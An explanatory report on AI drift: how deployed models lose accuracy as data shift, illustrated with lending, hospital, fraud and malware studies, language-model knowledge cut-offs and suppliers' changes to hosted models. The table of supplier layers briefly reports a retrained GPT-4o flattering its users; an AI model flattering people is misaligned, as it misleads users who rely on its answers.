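# How AI risk differs from traditional software risk because deployed models drift and change behaviour over time

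## What can change after an AI system is deployed?

Drift is any change over time in how a deployed AI system performs or behaves, whatever the cause. In a typical case, a bank tests a model that screens loan applications, finds few mistakes and starts using it. A year later, the model makes more mistakes than it did in the test, even though nobody has changed the code. Hospitals have the same problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct it, uses "AI aging" to describe a model getting worse in a setting that looks constant. The decline can be so gradual that nobody notices it without continuous measurement.

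According to *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a guide to running machine-learning projects, a deployed model's performance declines mainly because the data it receives differs from the data it was trained on. "Aging" is a loose metaphor for this decline, since the file that holds the model does not wear out. The equipment that supplies its data can, however, and the guide lists sensors that grow noisy or fail among the other causes.

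### What a test score describes

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. In machine learning, the developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit those outcomes well. The weights hold whatever patterns the training cases contained, including ones that were true only of the place and period they came from.

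Before launch, the developer measures the model's errors on test data, which are cases held back from training. A model can fit its training cases closely by picking up their quirks, and testing it on new cases exposes this. But the developer often draws the test cases from the same source as the training cases, so a good score shows only that the model works on more cases of that kind.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses public data from the online lender LendingClub. It splits the loans from 2013 into 107,843 for training and 26,961 for testing. The default rate was 15.6% in both sets, as expected for two samples from the same year, but 23.3% among 293,057 loans from 2016. A lender could run a statistically sound test on the held-back 2013 loans and still learn little about the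 borrowers of 2016. Statisticians use the term "dataset shift" for such a difference between training or test data and the data in use, and they distinguish several types.

Once deployed, an AI system handles real cases, in conditions that may differ from those of its tests in more than the date of the data. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They add that many AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same request, made twice, can produce two different answers. Drift is a change over time in the pattern of answers or in the share that is right, whereas this variation is present from the first day. If a tester compares one answer from January with one from June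 and they differ, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is drift or this ordinary variation.

### The model and the system around it

People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably, but the difference matters for drift. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. For present-day AI, they propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which specifies exactly how the weights turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and whatever configuration and extra components connect them.

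In a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, the model includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of additional trained weights that a developer attaches to adjust the model to a task. The model does not include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation), the database of company documents from which the assistant retrieves passages, or the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the assistant's word choice is. Filters that block certain inputs or outputs are a borderline case because some contain trained weights of their own.

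An operator can therefore change the assistant's behaviour considerably without modifying the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat for producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system they had built, because its components had elicited the behaviour from the underlying model.

Sun and colleagues define an AI system so that its users are outside it, in the environment that the interface connects to. Counting users as part of the system is more useful for studying drift. If staff come to rely on an assistant for questions they used to check themselves, the combined error rate of staff and assistant can change even when every technical component stays the same.

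Most deployed models do not learn from each use, because their weights stay fixed until someone changes them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The supplier may train a new version on user feedback, but that version is released separately. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks up stored text without changing its weights. According to the essay, learning during use had not reached the leading models at scale when it was published in January 2026.

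In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, developers also typically train a program and then freeze it. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes two commercial exceptions that kept learning in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day, took one and a half to two hours to release an update and collect data for the next one. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, deployed in 2021, updated itself from the results of its own matches.

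Drift can improve a deployed system, as it did for Cursor Tab and Lyft. Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, while Lyft gained over $30 million a year in revenue. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a deployed system only postpones the problem wherever the system still receives a usable measure of its success. Lyft's engineers were more guarded, writing that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before the global rollout.

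### Three sources of change

Even if the weights usually stay fixed after deployment, change can come from the world, from the supplier or operator, or from the use of the system itself.

The conditions an AI system was trained on can change after it is deployed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) starts with the case of a mortgage lender. When rates fall, more borrowers refinance, and loans can be repaid early at a faster rate than the lender's model predicted. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the example of fertility treatment. European clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more of them for later, so a model built on older records may no longer predict the chance of a live birth accurately. A system can also face events unlike any in its training data, as when a ride-matching system trained on ordinary weeks has to cope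 with a huge concert.

Suppliers and operators deliberately change deployed systems, though the people who depend on them may not hear about it. A supplier can replace the model's weights, and an operator can rewrite the system prompt, add documents to the database or tighten a filter. The goal can also change. If a regulator or management decides that the system should weigh safety or fairness differently, a system that behaves exactly as before performs worse against the new standard. In NIST workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, participants named the pace of vendors' releases as an obstacle because new features arrive in existing products before anyone has worked out how to monitor them.

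Use is the least obvious source of change. Each time Lyft's system sends a driver to a passenger, it changes the supply of cars for the next request. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video can shift what its viewers like. Use can also change a system through its memory. According to Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and the programming assistant Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Such notes accumulate, and some become inaccurate. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks over many sessions and found that they can degrade even when their weights are frozen, because their stored memory drifts. Their replies could still look well formed, which made the damage hard to notice.

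These sources of change mix in practice. Suppose a lender advertises on a website for freelancers and its applicants change as a result. The operator caused the change, but in the data it looks the same as a change in the labour market. Separating the sources still helps in working out how people would learn of a change. Somebody at the supplier or the operator knows about an edited prompt or a new set of weights and could in principle tell the others, but nobody sends a notice when borrowers start to behave differently.

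### Ranking borrowers and stating their risk

Drift often affects two aspects of a model's performance, discrimination and calibration, in different ways. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases by risk. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand borrowers a 10% risk of default, about a hundred of them will default.

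The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Among all possible pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it is the share in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size.

A hypothetical model sorts 300 borrowers into three groups of 100. In the test year, its default probabilities are exactly right. A year later, a recession has doubled the defaults in every group.

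| Predicted risk of default | Borrowers | Defaults in the test year | Defaults a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 40 |

The model still ranks the groups in the right order, and the AUC rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69. But every predicted probability is now half of what it should be. A lender that accepts anyone with a predicted risk of up to 10% makes 200 loans and expects 15 defaults, but gets 30. If it based its interest rates on the predictions, it charged too little on every loan.

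A simple correction would repair most of this. Statisticians write the relation between predicted and actual risk as

log-odds(actual risk) = α + β × log-odds(predicted risk),

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. Changing α moves all the probabilities up or down together, and changing β spreads them out or draws them in. In the table, keeping β at 1 and setting α to 0.88 turns predictions of 5%, 10% and 20% into about 11%, 21% and 38%, which is close to what happened. The mortgage lender in *Which Loans, Not How Many* has to decide whether its problem is of this kind, with only the level out of date, or whether the scores have stopped indicating which loans will be repaid early. The AUC cannot settle this by itself because, as the same paper points out, the attainable AUC also depends on the general level of risk and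 on how the scores are distributed.

The results for LendingClub's loans were much like those for the invented ones. When Shoeibi and colleagues applied models trained on 2013 loans to loans from 2016, the ranking of borrowers was stable, and new models trained on 2016 loans did little better on the same test cases. The predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes, but a single shift of α removed most of the mismatch. The study could not identify the cause. Its checks detected only fairly large artificial changes, so it may have missed smaller changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found a similar pattern. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, while the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of mistake changed from year to year.

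Poor calibration can greatly affect decisions even when a model's AUC looks reassuring. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, using results from a study of two million British patients. The model with an AUC of 0.776 overstated the risk, and at the customary threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The well-calibrated model, with an AUC of 0.771, would have selected 110.

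### A lender with 10,000 applications a year

As a hypothetical example of drift, a lender uses a model to screen 10,000 loan applications a year. The model errs when it passes an applicant who later defaults or rejects one who would have repaid, and each error costs the lender $500 on average. It errs on 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, whose incomes are harder to predict. When the lender tested the model, 90% of applicants were salaried and 10% were self-employed.

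| Applicants | Number a year | Error rate | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | $90,000 |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $50,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.8% | 280 | $140,000 |

The overall error rate of 2.8% is the salaried share of applicants times 2%, plus the self-employed share times 10%. Self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants but account for more than a third of the errors. The model's weights affect the error rate for each group but not the 90/10 split between them, which depends on who applies. The two error rates can also change, since a recession that upset the model's calibration, as in the earlier table, could raise both.

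Real credit analysts face the same difficulty with summary figures. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a model's scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. According to *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a change in this statistic from one period to the next can reflect a different mix of business, shifts in the model's inputs or a real deterioration of the model, and it is not straightforward to separate these causes.

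Anyone who certifies, manages or insures such a system relies on an earlier measurement of particular weights on particular cases. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating language models after release, notes that benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one specific set of weights, so changing the weights forfeits the certification. If the applicants change, the certificate remains formally valid but can become wrong. The lender's certifier approved an error rate of 2.8%, and its manager budgeted $140,000. An insurer covering the cost of errors would have started from the same figures, but would have to pay for whatever errors the model made afterwards.

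## Why does an untouched model get worse, and how fast?

The arithmetic behind the lender's error rate of 2.8% holds for any model. Let x stand for the inputs of a case, such as an applicant's income, job and debts, and y for the outcome, such as default or repayment. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two. If e(x) is the probability that the model errs on a case with inputs x, then

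overall error = Σ P(x) × e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs.

A model with fixed weights gives the same output, or at least the same distribution of outputs, for the same inputs. Its expected error on those inputs, e(x), can therefore change only if P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given inputs x, changes. Its overall error also depends on how common each x is, so apart from chance differences between samples, an untouched model gets worse only when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. Someone who watches only the average outcome may miss such a change, because a distribution can shift in many ways without changing its average.

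### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y).

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines the types of dataset shift by which factor changes and gives a medical example of each.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, developers might train a model on elderly patients and doctors might then use it on younger ones, for whom the same signs still point to the same diagnosis. The model's accuracy on any given kind of patient stays the same, but the mix of patients changes. Its overall error rises if the new patients are harder to diagnose and falls if they are easier.

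In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. Guan and colleagues give the example of a new clinical guideline that leads to a different diagnosis for the same patient features. For the lender, a wave of layoffs would make a good salary a weaker sign that an applicant will repay, though nothing on the application forms would look unusual.

Label shift comes from the second way of splitting. P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same, which suits cases where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces its symptoms. In an outbreak more people are ill, but the ill have the same symptoms as before. Bayes' rule then gives

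odds(y = 1 | x) = odds(y = 1) × P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0).

The ratio at the end stays fixed, so everyone's odds change by the same factor. Guan and colleagues consider a sepsis model that is moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If that is the only difference between the hospitals, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. When the model predicts a 10% risk, the true risk is now 20%, and when it predicts 30%, the true risk is 49%. In the log-odds equation for calibration, α moves from 0 to 0.81 and β stays at 1.

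Pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, because P(x|y) stays fixed and so the scores of people who had the outcome and of people who did not keep the same distributions. Shoeibi and colleagues found that a model still ranked LendingClub borrowers well but misstated their risk, which label shift could explain. If label shift alone had raised the default rate there from 15.6% to 23.3%, every borrower's odds of default would have risen by a factor of 1.64, and a predicted risk of 10% should have been about 15%. Other changes can produce the same pattern, however, so it does not prove that label shift was the cause.

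The types also overlap. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the sepsis example shows, so it usually counts as concept shift too. Whether a change is covariate or concept shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. If the lender's model has no information about the economy, a recession makes apparently identical applicants riskier, which is concept shift. If the unemployment rate is one of the inputs, the recession changes the inputs, which is covariate shift. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes a mortgage model that uses national unemployment and recent house prices, so the same warning sign in a borrower's record can count for more in a downturn. Developers can fit such an adjustment properly only if their training data include a downturn.

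### The lender after each shift

Suppose an advertising campaign attracts freelancers, and self-employed people come to make up 40% of the lender's applicants. This change in the mix of applicants is an example of covariate shift. The model still errs on 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, but its overall error rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, nearly double the old figure.

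Suppose instead that the mix stays at 90% and 10%, but layoffs make salaried applicants harder to judge, and the model's error rate on them rises from 2% to 5%. This is concept shift. The overall error is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%.

| Situation | Salaried | Self-employed | Errors a year | Overall error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the test | 9,000 at 2% | 1,000 at 10% | 280 | 2.8% | $140,000 |
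| The mix changes | 6,000 at 2% | 4,000 at 10% | 520 | 5.2% | $260,000 |
| Salaried applicants become harder to judge | 9,000 at 5% | 1,000 at 10% | 550 | 5.5% | $275,000 |
| Both | 6,000 at 5% | 4,000 at 10% | 700 | 7.0% | $350,000 |

A manager who saw only the yearly totals, 520 errors and 550, could hardly tell the two cases apart. After the change of mix, the extra errors are all among the self-employed, whom the manager already knew to be difficult, while after the layoffs they are among the salaried applicants, who had seemed safe. Even the error rate for each group may not show which kind of change happened, since the rate for salaried applicants could also rise because more of them are on short contracts, which would be a change of mix inside the group.

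If both changes happen, the error rate rises by 4.2 percentage points. That is less than the sum of the separate rises (2.4 and 2.7), because salaried applicants, on whom the model now errs more often, now make up a smaller share of applicants.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Any of these shifts can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. If the largest employer in the region closes, the lender's risks change within weeks. If self-employment grows from 10% to 40% of applicants over five years, the overall error rises by about half a percentage point a year, which a manager could easily put down to chance. If freelancers apply mostly in the weeks before their tax bills are due, errors will rise in those weeks every year and then fall, however old the model is. A lender that tested its model in a quiet quarter and checked it in a busy one would see a temporary drop in accuracy.

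Sudden changes can be very large, as when mortgage default rates changed tenfold during the 2008 housing crisis (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026, *Drift or Immaturity?*). A model can also fail suddenly without a shift in the distribution. Guan and colleagues point out that one corrupted scan or extreme laboratory value can produce a confident wrong answer on a day when every other case is normal.

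### What the 91% figure measures

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to measure decay across several industries, found that models got worse with age in 91% of cases, a figure that is still widely quoted. The study applied four common types of model to each of 32 datasets, making 128 cases. Two datasets covered the weather in Basel, four covered patients' waiting times at outpatient clinics, 15 covered departure delays at US airports and 11 covered the share prices of large US companies. The models were ridge regression (a linear method), random forests and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees) and a neural network.

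The team then simulated thousands of deployments. For each one they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it and tested the model on data from some number of days afterwards. They compared the two errors with the ratio

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training.

A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Just after training, the typical value was close to 1, as it should be.

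The declines took several forms. In some pairings the error grew slowly, at most linearly. In others the model stayed accurate for a year or more and then failed abruptly. In others still, the typical error remained reasonable but the gap between good and bad results widened, which an average would have hidden. Some errors followed a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the raw data had no seasonal pattern and the model was predicting less than an hour ahead. For one weather dataset, training the neural network on three months of data instead of a full year made the cycle stronger and its peaks higher.

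Vela and colleagues do not say how much the error had to grow, or for how long, to count as degradation. They define an accurate model as one whose squared error stays below twice its starting value, but they apply this test only to two sample datasets, as an illustration. The 91% is therefore the share of pairings in which the team saw some decline, and an operator cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose or how soon.

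The 91% figure also can't be generalised to all AI systems in use. Of the 32 datasets, 26 cover airport delays or share prices. Delays at one airport resemble delays at another, so the 128 pairings of model and dataset amount to far fewer independent tests. All the models predict a number from data recorded over time, and none classifies loan applicants, reads scans or answers questions. The error measure can mislead for share prices, because when a share's price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error. However, the study deliberately used datasets without abrupt changes, which excludes the events most likely to ruin a model.

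Some models did not age noticeably. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network trained on the same data began to fail after one. Vela and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that ageing is a distinct phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain, and that developers should look for its causes in the models. The error equation supports only part of this conclusion. A fixed model's expected error cannot change unless the joint distribution does, so every real decline involves some change in the data. But the same change can be harmless for one model and serious for another, depending on how each behaves on the inputs that become more common. For instance, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a price above the highest one there, whereas a linear model can extend a trend.

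### How quickly hospital models decline

Hospital studies report losses in more practical terms, and the losses vary widely. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) used 107,653 intensive care admissions at 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. Every model predicted deaths with an AUC above 0.85. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.8516, less than 0.03 below the 0.8783 of the model trained on 2017 data. The highest score, 0.8809, came from the 2013 data, so newer data were not always better. For length of stay, the average error was 2.72 days with the 2008 data and 2.62 with the 2017 data, a difference of less than two and a half hours.

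These results are reassuring only about ranking. Zhao and colleagues do not report how calibration changed with the age of the training data. Poor calibration was the problem with an older tool, the APACHE IV risk score, which Hong Kong's hospitals adopted in 2007 and which overestimated deaths there between 2008 and 2018. The study's data also end in March 2019, before the pandemic.

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, using Polish registry data on 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units, mostly in Silesia. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods between 2010 and 2020, then four times fitted a model to the earlier periods and tested it on the next one. The AUC on the new periods ranged from 0.752 to 0.795 and averaged 0.772, about the same as the 0.769 for a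 model fitted to and tested on the full data. The slope β stayed between 0.99 and 1.19, so the relative importance of the risk factors still held. However, the model overestimated overall mortality in the last period, predicting that 44.4% of patients would die when 40.5% did. Each test looked only one period ahead, so the results are weaker evidence than the Hong Kong study about a model that hospitals leave alone for a decade.

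The registry also shows how hard it is to establish concept shift. Liberski and colleagues examined 48 patient characteristics and found that the association with death changed over time for 22 of them. Patients with high blood pressure had lower odds of dying than other patients in the first period (an odds ratio of 0.85) but higher odds afterwards. It is implausible that the effect of high blood pressure on the body reversed within a few years. More likely, the diagnosis came to cover different people, since doctors recorded it for 37.5% of patients in the first period and 61.1% in the last. The registry changed too, as the number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15. Only six of the 22 changes remained after adjustment for both the recorded mix of patients and the units. High blood pressure was among the six, so the adjustments evidently did not capture everything about who received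 the diagnosis.

A model in a Romanian hospital declined far faster. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* (Luchian, Salim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to predict which infections with *Acinetobacter*, a bacterium that causes problems in intensive care units, would resist every antibiotic. The model's AUC fell from 0.924 on 2020–2023 data to 0.586 on infections from 2024, and its Brier score rose from 0.088 to 0.326. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the model's 2024 result.

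Resistance had meanwhile fallen from 75.7% of infections to 37.6%. This change in the frequency of outcomes, called label shift, could explain much of the worse Brier score, since predicting the old rate of 75.7% for every infection in 2024 would have scored 0.38. But label shift alone cannot explain the fall in the AUC. Either the typical inputs for resistant and non-resistant infections also changed, or the model was never as good as its AUC of 0.924 suggested.

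There are reasons to suspect the original score. The study covered only 270 infections and used 65 inputs. The paper gives the number of training cases as 210 in some places and 177 in others, and its yearly counts add up to 177. The inputs also included the laboratory results for 25 antibiotics, which the team had used to derive the answer the model was supposed to predict. A well-fitted model should have recovered that answer in any year. The case shows that a model with an excellent test score can become nearly useless within a year, but part of the apparent decline may be due to an original score that was too high.

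Calibration can also worsen within months. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a model developed on operations up to March 2024 and tested on patients at the same hospital over the next five months. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.881, but the Brier score worsened from 0.129 to 0.192. The model overstated the average risk and its probabilities were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58. Unlike in Silesia, shifting every prediction by the same amount would not have fixed the calibration. These figures are rough because the later group had 152 patients.

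Larger studies that Guan and colleagues review point to slower change. Models built and tested on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records to predict deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year, though their performance gradually declined. Over nine years, seven models that predicted acute kidney injury stayed about as good at ranking patients by risk, but the probabilities they gave became less accurate.

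### Credit, fraud and malware

Lenders have trouble measuring a model's decay because the outcomes arrive late. A borrower may default years after taking out a mortgage, and until then the loan counts as good. If 12% of a group of loans will default by a fixed age and a quarter of those defaults have happened so far, the recorded default rate is 3%. An analyst could conclude that borrowers had become safer and that an older model now exaggerated their risk, although nothing had changed.

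Yin and colleagues measured this mistake on 4.2 million mortgages. They trained models on records in which recent loans had not yet had time to default. For loans from the six most recent years, the predicted default rates were too low, with a median error of 59% to 66%. Correcting for the missing time reduced the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% in the crisis years of 2006 to 2012, when borrowers' behaviour was also changing.

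The LendingClub data have a related weakness, because they include only loans whose final status was already known and do not show when the records closed. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the rise in defaults between 2013 and 2016 came from riskier borrowers and how much came from counting only the 2016 loans that had finished when the records closed.

Fraud data again show that large changes in the inputs need not harm every model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained two kinds of fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a set of transactions and tested them on four later periods. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution. A random forest trained on labelled frauds showed no significant loss of AUC. An isolation forest, which learns without fraud labels and flags transactions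 that are easy to separate from the rest, had its F1 score fall from 0.27 to 0.20 between the first and last periods. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The comparison is imperfect because F1 depends on how common fraud is, whereas AUC does not.

People who write malware change their methods on purpose. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a detector trained on three months of files got worse even though its AUC stayed above 0.998 in every later month. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in the worst month. Malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of familiar ones. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools that look for the internet domain names that malware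 generates automatically. The letter patterns these tools learn become obsolete as the generating programs change.

### Language models and the knowledge cut-off

A large language model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cut-off, and the weights contain nothing about later events. When an election changes who holds an office, the question of who holds it has a new correct answer, which is concept shift. Questions about people and products that did not exist before the cut-off are new inputs. An operator can connect the model to a search engine or database that supplies newer facts, but this does not update the weights.

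*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six openly available models with cut-offs between September 2022 and June 2024. Llama 2, which had the earliest cut-off, gave more outdated answers and more invented ones than the other five, partly because more of the years in the questions fell after its cut-off.

Models with the same gap in their knowledge can handle it very differently. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), refusal rates for questions about events after a model's knowledge ended ranged from 13% for a small Gemma 3 model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. But if a model whose training text ended before the boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025 says he is still alive, the user can't tell from the answer that it is out of date.

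The published cut-off date is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months beyond it. One model's responses denied any knowledge of events from November 2023 onwards. But when the system prompt gave November 2023 as its cut-off, it produced information about the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. Knowledge can also be older than the date suggests, which leaves a model partly out of date on the day of its release. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were correct for an earlier year, even though newer ones were available before the cut-off in about 2023.

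However, scores on newer material can be lower for reasons other than decay. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine recent models on puzzles that people had written and posted online. Every model did worse on puzzles from after the cut-off than on those from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 24 points (Grok 4.7). The answer to a puzzle does not normally change over time. The older puzzles may have been in the training data, which would have inflated the scores on them, or the newer puzzles may be harder. The drops are also uncertain because there were only 56 newer puzzles, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error.

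More recent training text seems to help a little even on questions about events that no model could have read about. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), five of six small models improved on such questions after further training on newer text. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What sets the speed of decay

Over a short period, the error equation gives

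change in error ≈ Σ (change in P(x)) × e(x) + Σ P(x) × (change in e(x)).

The lender's model errs on 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, so each percentage point of applicants that moves from salaried to self-employed raises the overall error rate by 0.08 points. That adds eight errors a year and costs $4,000. How many points move each year depends on the labour market and the lender's own advertising. A model with the same error rate for both groups would not get worse as the mix changed, however fast it changed. The second term depends on how quickly the link between inputs and outcomes changes, and on whether the model relies on the affected inputs.

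There is no general rate of decay. In Hong Kong, AUC fell by about 0.003 on average for each extra year of a model's age. The Romanian model's AUC fell by 0.338 in about a year, over a hundred times as much, and an average of the two would not be useful to either hospital. Whether decay is visible also depends on the measure used. The Silesian model showed no decay in its AUC but a clear error in its predicted death rate.

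A single system does not necessarily get worse at a steady rate. A mortgage lender that measured its model's decline from 2004 to 2006 would have learned little about how fast it would decline in 2008. Deployment itself can affect the rate, because fraudsters and malware authors adapt when a detector starts to catch them, and because a model's decisions can alter the data it later receives.

An operator can still estimate how fast its own system will get worse by copying the Hong Kong design, training models on successive past years and testing them all on a recent one. The lender could also take the past rate of change in its mix of applicants and multiply it by 0.08. Both estimates assume that conditions will keep changing as they have in the past. For the lender, they would cover slow growth in freelance work but not the closure of the region's largest employer.

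## How can a hosted model change when the customer changes nothing?

The calculations for an untouched model apply when its operator holds the weights and decides when to change them. Many operators instead use a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers and which customers reach over the internet. Some customers use a finished product such as ChatGPT, while others connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests and receiving answers. In both cases the supplier can change how the model answers while the customer's code, prompts and data stay the same. In the error equation, e(x) can then rise or fall even if the inputs and the correct answers are the same as they were at the test.

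### The layers a supplier can alter

A request to a hosted model passes through several layers, and the supplier can change each one separately. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and two Anthropic reports on faults in the Claude models, *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Layer | What it controls | A change to it |
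|---|---|---|
| Weights | The patterns the model learned in training | April 2025: a retrained GPT-4o flattered its users |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | January 2026: OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works on a problem before it answers | January 2026: OpenAI shortened a setting called "Extended" by accident |
| Memory handling | Which earlier text the model receives again | March 2026: a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning |
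| Safety filters and routing | What the supplier blocks, and which model answers | By October 2025: OpenAI's router sent messages that showed acute distress to a different model |
| Serving software | How the supplier's chips run the model and pick each word | August 2025: a fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers |

An API customer normally writes the system prompt and chooses the reasoning effort, so the supplier's changes reach the customer mainly through the weights, filters and serving software. In a finished product, the supplier controls all six layers. Even a setting the user has chosen may change. For 25 days, ChatGPT users who had picked "Extended" thinking to get slower, more careful answers got less thinking than they had asked for, until OpenAI noticed its mistake and restored the setting on February 4.

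### Pinned versions, moving names and retirement

Customers request a hosted model by name, and the provider can change the model behind some names. A pinned version has its own name and stays fixed, but some other names point to whichever model is newest. For example, chat-latest points to the model currently in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*. OpenAI put a new model behind that name on October 7, 2026, and, according to its *Changelog*, did so again on November 24. OpenAI recommends other models for business use. Google has similar names for its Gemini models and emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind one.

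The two kinds of name are easy to confuse. The name gpt-5.2-chat-latest contains a version number, but OpenAI updated the model behind it in February 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the most recent dated version of that model, while the almost identical claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the confusion between them "a common misconception".

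A customer who pins a model version can still see its behaviour change. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that its dated versions did not change and that they could rely on stable performance. In its current documentation, Anthropic still promises that the weights stay fixed, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word, can all change. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, and tells customers who notice an unexpected difference in a pinned version that such an update is the most likely cause.

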